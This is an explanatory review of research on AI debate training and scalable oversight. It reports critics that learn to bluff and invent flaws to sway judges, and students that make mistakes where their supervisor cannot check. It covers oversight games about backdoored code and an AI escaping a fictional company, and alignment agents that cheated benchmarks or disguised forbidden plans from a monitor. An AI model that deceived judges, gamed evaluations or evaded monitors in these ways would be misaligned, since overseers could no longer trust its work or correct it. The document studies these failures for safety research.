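Other changes worked less well. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and making the solver write numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. In preliminary tests, using critics that weren't trained along with the solver worked no better than RLAIF.

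### Critics that bluff

The standard prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. It loses reward whenever it persuades the judge that a solution is correct. A prompt that asked only for the strongest evidence against the solution produced the same behaviour. The critic learned to point out real gaps, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

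When critiques had no length limit, they grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured wordy arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's post about the paper. If the critic wins no matter what the solver writes, correct and incorrect solutions get nearly the same reward, so the solver has almost nothing to learn from.

The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. All three limits kept training stable. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, but accuracy held up. However, even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. The researchers think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players. A developer could at least notice this failure without an answer key, because the critic's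 share of wins would approach 100%.

A better-informed critic wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to train critics on solutions from a fixed model. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect learned to do so well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict improved only slowly. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic could recognise errors better than the judge, but during training the critic also has to learn how to convey that knowledge to the judge. The judge may change its verdict too rarely for the critic to learn this, or its verdicts may be too noisy.

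### A weaker judge and a longer debate

The standard judge could solve two-thirds of the problems without help, so it didn't depend entirely on the debate. To make it more dependent, the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, the RLAIF run went wrong much sooner. Debate with one critique held up better, and adding a rebuttal by the solver worked best, with accuracy on new problems nearly matching that of ordinary debate with the full judge. The rebuttal had made no difference with the full judge, whose verdicts were already stable.

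The debates themselves were worse. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied with capital letters and accusations. More rounds improved the solver's first answer without making either side more honest. That may be acceptable if the developer keeps only that first answer, but it would be a serious drawback if people had to rely on the critiques.

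Asking the judge to solve the problem first doesn't help when the judge is weak. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested this with judges of different sizes assessing computer programs. Solving the problem first helped every judge that could do the task, but made the smallest one, which couldn't, less reliable.

### Telling the model to mislead

The DeepMind researchers also told the solver to hide a subtle mistake in its work and give a wrong final answer. At first it followed the instruction, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction in the visible solution. As training went on, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly, and its peak accuracy came close to an ordinary solver's. This also happened under RLAIF, although the judge stayed more reliable when there was a critic.

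Training didn't correct critics told to mislead the judge as it did solvers. With the weakened judge, these critics kept inventing arithmetic errors. This is because a solver loses reward when the judge notices a wrong answer, while a critic gains reward from any invented flaw the judge believes.

The researchers call this a relatively mild test. The instruction made the solver behave badly from the start, so training could penalise the bad behaviour. In the case that worries Hubinger, a model behaves well to protect a hidden goal, so training would have nothing to penalise. The post gives a more modest reason to expect safer models. If a coding agent earns reward by tampering with its tests, it may learn that the ends justify the means in other situations too. A critic that exposes the tampering could prevent this, but the mathematics experiments didn't test whether it would.

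### Why other experiments disagree

Two other teams studied similar debates in 2026, and their results are less encouraging about the critic. Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics. Gould and colleagues imitated training by having models write many solutions and critiques for each problem, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge.

| | DeepMind | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
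|---|---|---|---|
| Main debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B |
| Problems | AIME-style mathematics | MATH, an easier set | Code, logic puzzles, formal proofs |
| Restriction on debaters | Critiques of up to 150 words | 768 tokens per turn | No private reasoning |
| Method | Training | Training | Selection |

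Wells and colleagues found that the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded objections. In a longer version of the debate, the critic agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected correct solutions more and more often.

A solver can still improve under such a judge. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the critic's attacks lead the judge to reject 70% of the correct solutions and 95% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. But it is still six times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one, so training favours correct solutions.

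In both training experiments, the solver improved and the critic learned to bluff, but the results differ on whether the judge's verdicts continue to match the truth. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and suggests that this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning. If so, some of the gain in accuracy could come from learning to solve familiar problems in less space. Easy problems also leave the critic with few real errors to find. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most one debate in twenty against a good judge, so it has a strong incentive to invent errors.

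The judge's strength probably matters too. Bluffs also swayed DeepMind's weakened judge, and Wells and colleagues found that a stronger judge's performance declined more slowly. But the experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference is decisive. Wells and colleagues also based their main comparison on one random seed.

Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic made the selected solutions more accurate, but that choosing the most effective critiques added little. DeepMind, by contrast, found that the critic has to train along with the solver. The explanation may be that an untrained critic is good enough when the solver's answers are only selected, but not when the solver is trained. Picking the best of ten responses makes any particular response at most ten times as likely, so a trick that appears in one answer in a thousand would still appear in at most one in a hundred,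 while training can spread it to nearly all of them.

Selection can still reveal common weaknesses without any training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, choosing the program the judge ranked highest among 16 candidates reproduced the pattern of reward hacking.

Guan and Hou (2026) report the least encouraging result in *When Debate Fails*. They trained models on questions about QuALITY stories using prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to withstand obfuscated arguments. The models ended up exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or saying nothing informative. Guan and Hou conclude that even when a game rewards honesty in theory, models may never learn the honest strategy through ordinary training.

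The paper argues that small scale isn't the only cause, but its experiment can't rule that out. The models had 1 billion parameters, and the prover received at most 20 updates. Even without training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, and a model that struggles to follow the rules of a game is unlikely to learn its best strategy.

### Beyond problems with an answer key

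The DeepMind results cover only competition mathematics. The judge ruled only on the final answer, which took away some of debate's usual advantage, because a critic may find a real flaw in a solution that still reaches the right answer. The judge may then have to work out the answer itself. A solver can also earn full reward for a lucky answer, as it can under RLVR.

The solver and judge were both Gemini models with similar training. A judge from another developer, or a person supervising a much stronger model, might make different mistakes. Debate also took more training steps than RLAIF to reach its peak. Giving the critic a separate network, so that the two roles don't interfere with each other's learning, would double the memory needed.

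Developers most need a method like debate for tasks that have no answer key, such as summarising long documents or doing open-ended research, so a test on these tasks needs another measure of quality. The DeepMind team suggests training with smaller models and scoring the results with a stronger judge that is kept out of training. But the stronger judge might share the training judge's bias toward confident or wordy answers. To check the stronger judge, experts with plenty of time would have to grade a sample of the same answers without knowing which method produced them. Researchers could also plant known errors in some documents and count how many the trained model repeats.

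The experts should grade answers from several points in training, because the main claim is that debate prevents a later decline. Testing that claim also takes far fewer graded answers than comparing peak accuracy. Researchers would need roughly 7,000 graded answers per method for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point lead like the one in the mathematics experiment, but only about 300 to detect a fall from 75% to 65%. The comparison should include RLAIF at the same learning rate and debate with an untrained critic. The researchers would also have to set the word limit before seeing any grades, since a developer without an answer key couldn't use accuracy to choose it.

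## Does oversight still work when the model is far stronger than its overseer?

Unlike the judge in Google DeepMind's debate training, a person supervising a superhuman model might be too far behind it to judge its work. Nobody can test this yet, but researchers can pair models of very different strength and see how oversight changes as the gap grows.

### Oversight as a contest between rated players

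Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. They gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the opponent. The difference in ratings predicts who wins:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

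An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model plays perfectly. A simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. They also tested four games that more closely resemble real oversight. The last column of the table estimates how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of intermediate overseers.

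| Game | What the overseer has to do | As models get stronger | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players find the secret enemy among them | Both roles improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both roles improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
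| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | Overseers improve, opponents barely | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas an overseer who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

The trends are more encouraging than the success rates. In debate and wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In the code game, stronger opponents did win more often, but mainly because more of their backdoors worked. They were no better at hiding a working backdoor.

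The games were simple, and the researchers told the opponent to misbehave. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and a language model decided whether the AI in the wargame had escaped. The percentages also assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. They are better evidence that results depend heavily on the task than of how often any real system would evade its overseers.

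Engels and colleagues recommend forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and give the opponent little benefit from being smarter. *FormalJudge* (2026) tries to achieve this by giving the judge model less to decide. The model only extracts simple facts from the record of an agent's actions, and a logic program works out whether those actions break a rule. In tests with Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, but the new method's accuracy stayed above 90%, even when the smallest model judged the largest. However, someone has to write the rules in advance, and the decisive facts have to appear in the record. The method could therefore miss a misleading research plan that breaks no written rule.

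### Chains in which each model oversees the next

Many plans for overseeing superhuman models rely on bootstrapping, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Engels and colleagues calculate when this works better than a single large step. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the probabilities of success for each step.

The following chain is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and the game gives the overseer an advantage of 400 points over an equally capable opponent. The chance of success at each step is

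1 / (1 + 10^((gap − advantage) / 400))

where the gap is the 400 points divided by the number of steps.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 | 88% | 37% |

Two steps do better than one because each step is much easier. With more steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. Even against an equally capable opponent, this overseer would fail 9% of the time, so a very long chain is almost certain to fail at some step.

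Without the 400-point advantage, a chain would lower the success rate, from 9% with one step to 6% with two. Engels and colleagues derive a formula for games in which both roles improve at the same rate. Under that formula, if the advantage is very large, the best number of steps is about one for every 174 points of the total gap.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps fail independently, which may not be true. If all four overseers in the example failed in the same cases, the chain would succeed 85% of the time instead of 52%. But one failure could also cause the next, because a model that passes its check with a hidden flaw is a worse overseer than its rating suggests. The calculation ignores such flaws. It treats every model that loses its game as trustworthy from then on, although catching a model's backdoor doesn't make the model trustworthy. Engels and colleagues played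 only single steps, so no experiment has yet tested their chains as a whole.

Nor would a developer face this risk only once. If each round of oversight fails with probability p, and one failure means permanent loss of control, the time until the chance of still being in control falls to 50% is

half-life = time between rounds × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

With a 10% risk in each round and a new round every six months, the half-life is a little over three years. A success rate of 58%, the best in the example, would be far too low for this purpose. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a US safety goal for nuclear reactors of less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of operation.

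### Behaving well only where the supervisor can check

In these games, the opponent had instructions to evade oversight, but training can produce a similar pattern without them. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had a weak model label which of two replies was more harmless, then trained a stronger model on the labels. They also trained the stronger model towards a conflicting goal, such as helpfulness. This made it worse at recognising harmless replies, and the researchers examined where the new mistakes occurred.

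Their "deception score" is the share of these mistakes on questions that the strong model could answer and its supervisor could not. They counted a model as able to answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer with at least 75% confidence. Scores in the first set of experiments were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 with the weakest supervisor. At 0.5, half the new mistakes were ones that the strong model was able to avoid and the supervisor was least able to notice.

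The score rose as the gap between the models widened. Part of this increase is automatic, because a stronger student can answer more questions that its supervisor can't. If such questions make up 30% of the total, mistakes spread randomly across all questions would give a score of 0.3. Yang and colleagues checked this for one supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the share of such questions.

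This could happen without the student intending to deceive. Where the supervisor is unsure, its labels are weak or wrong, so the student learns less from them and the second goal can more easily change its answer. Training only on labels that were both confident and correct didn't help, which fits this explanation because those labels leave out the questions the supervisor is unsure about. Adding an intermediate model between the supervisor and the student reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

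Whether or not the student intends these mistakes, a spot check by the supervisor would find few of them and make the student look safer to a developer than it is. Osooli and colleagues, who warned of confident errors in a weak teacher's blind spots, measure these errors separately from a broader category that includes errors the teacher makes confidently too. The distinction is useful because a better teacher could remove the errors the student inherits but might still miss new ones.

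*When Agents Collude* (2026) studies whether a weaker but more honest model can make a stronger one less deceptive. The stronger model acts in situations that put it under pressure to deceive, and the weaker model supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next token. The stronger model therefore gets feedback on situations that its own behaviour leads to, not only on examples from the weaker model. But if the weaker model doesn't detect a lie, its probabilities can't steer the stronger model away from it.

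### Letting agents do the alignment research

If oversight needs better methods for each generation of models, AI agents could help find them. In Anthropic's April 2026 study, agents looked for better ways to train on weak labels. Anthropic published a broader study in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

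Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, wrote training programs for a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and shared their results. Each program could train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data, and another copy of Claude read their code before it ran.

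Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the equivalent of a PGR, the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closed. They combined these values with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when improvement is uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

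Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they improved behaviour in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool that provokes misbehaviour in longer conversations. These results make it unlikely that the agents had only fitted their methods to the benchmarks. Training methods tuned on only one benchmark didn't carry over, so using several benchmarks seems to have mattered.

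### Agents against 28 researchers

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their measured scores differed only by chance, the highest would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Anthropic's most striking figure, that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20%, also compares the agents' best method with the average of six human ideas. Anthropic says the agents did 20% better than the best human idea.

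The study gives good evidence that agents are useful for trying many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for the researchers. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results, but people had already done much of the difficult work by deciding which failures to study and building the tests for them.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to improve a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet also developed its data using Petri, the same tool that produced the scores, and the test covered only the ten chosen failures. Nobody checked whether the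 improvement would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents produced across the study. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the cheating methods became a reported result. The monitor was the same model as the agents, so it may have missed cheating that this model doesn't recognise. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning.

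### Errors that reviewers let pass

Agents can use a benchmark to check whether a training method raised a score, but someone still has to judge what the score means for safety. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute see the main danger in such judgments. They argue that even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe.

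One concern is with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Training on human approval would not correct the errors that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py" and so reveal its purpose to the model being tested.

Combining many results is another such task. Suppose ten studies test a new model for scheming, and each has a 50% chance of missing it if it is there. If they fail independently, all ten would miss it about once in a thousand cases. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all would miss the scheming if it is false, the chance that all ten miss it is about 10%. Someone who initially thought scheming was 50% likely should then still consider it about 9% likely after ten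 clean results, compared with 0.1% if the studies failed independently. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share such assumptions.

In most of science, later experiments expose mistakes like these, but with a dangerous AI system that could happen too late. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing oversight methods solve the problem. Debate can break a safety assessment into smaller questions, but some of those questions will still require difficult judgment, and someone has to combine the uncertain answers. Prover-estimator debate helps a little with this, but only when the arguments are stable.

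Chen and colleagues consider their own project comparatively safe because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a method works. In the first version of their report, they made the stronger claim that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides. The later wording is more accurate, since people choose the benchmarks and some benchmarks use a language model as the judge. The two papers are compatible because Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that agents can improve scores people already trust, while Bowkis and colleagues ask how anyone would know which scores to trust for a much stronger model.

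However, they argue their case without measuring whether AI research contains more hidden errors than human research. They suggest ways to find out. One team could have an agent hide mistakes in a collection of papers, and another team, with AI help, could try to find them. Researchers could also give agents problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so that the right conclusions are known but the agents haven't seen them.

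### Checking whether people still understand the work

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, worry that people can't keep up with the volume of automated research. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also says Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the output, without necessarily understanding it.

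Bodkin and colleagues also claim that nobody has documented a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. They cite no survey of the companies, and whether the claim is true depends on what counts as such a protocol. If AI review and AI feedback count, the companies' own publications on code review and RLAIF contradict it. If only methods such as debate and weak-to-strong training count, the claim is more plausible. Google DeepMind trained models by debate in a research experiment, and Anthropic tried a weak-to-strong method on its production system but saw no clear gain. But companies don't publish everything they do, so the lack of documentation is weak evidence that nobody uses these methods.

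The paper proposes that independent auditors regularly pick a piece of research, such as a new training method, and question the people responsible for it, as in a thesis defence. The researchers would have to explain, without asking an AI, how the work was designed, what it does and how they interpreted the results. At least one of them would have to understand each important part. If nobody understands a part, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depends on the work until someone does.

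Auditors would sample the work instead of examining all of it. If a share f of projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With 17 random audits, the chance of finding at least one failure is 99% if a quarter of projects would fail, but only 58% if one in twenty would. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding the one project that nobody understands. To find that project, auditors would have to look for warning signs, such as large changes that received little human review.

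The evidence that understanding is declining is indirect. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found more code and fewer human review comments per line. Reviewers may comment less because they have stopped reading closely, because the code has improved, or because another program has already caught the simple mistakes. An audit would test understanding more directly.

Passing an audit wouldn't show that the research is right, because a team could explain its ten studies perfectly and still share the false assumption behind them. The rules also don't require anyone to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field currently understands. If a future agent produced a safety argument that no person could follow, the team would fail the audit, however good the argument was. The company would then have to do without the result, wait until someone understood it, or stop requiring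 that a person understand it.
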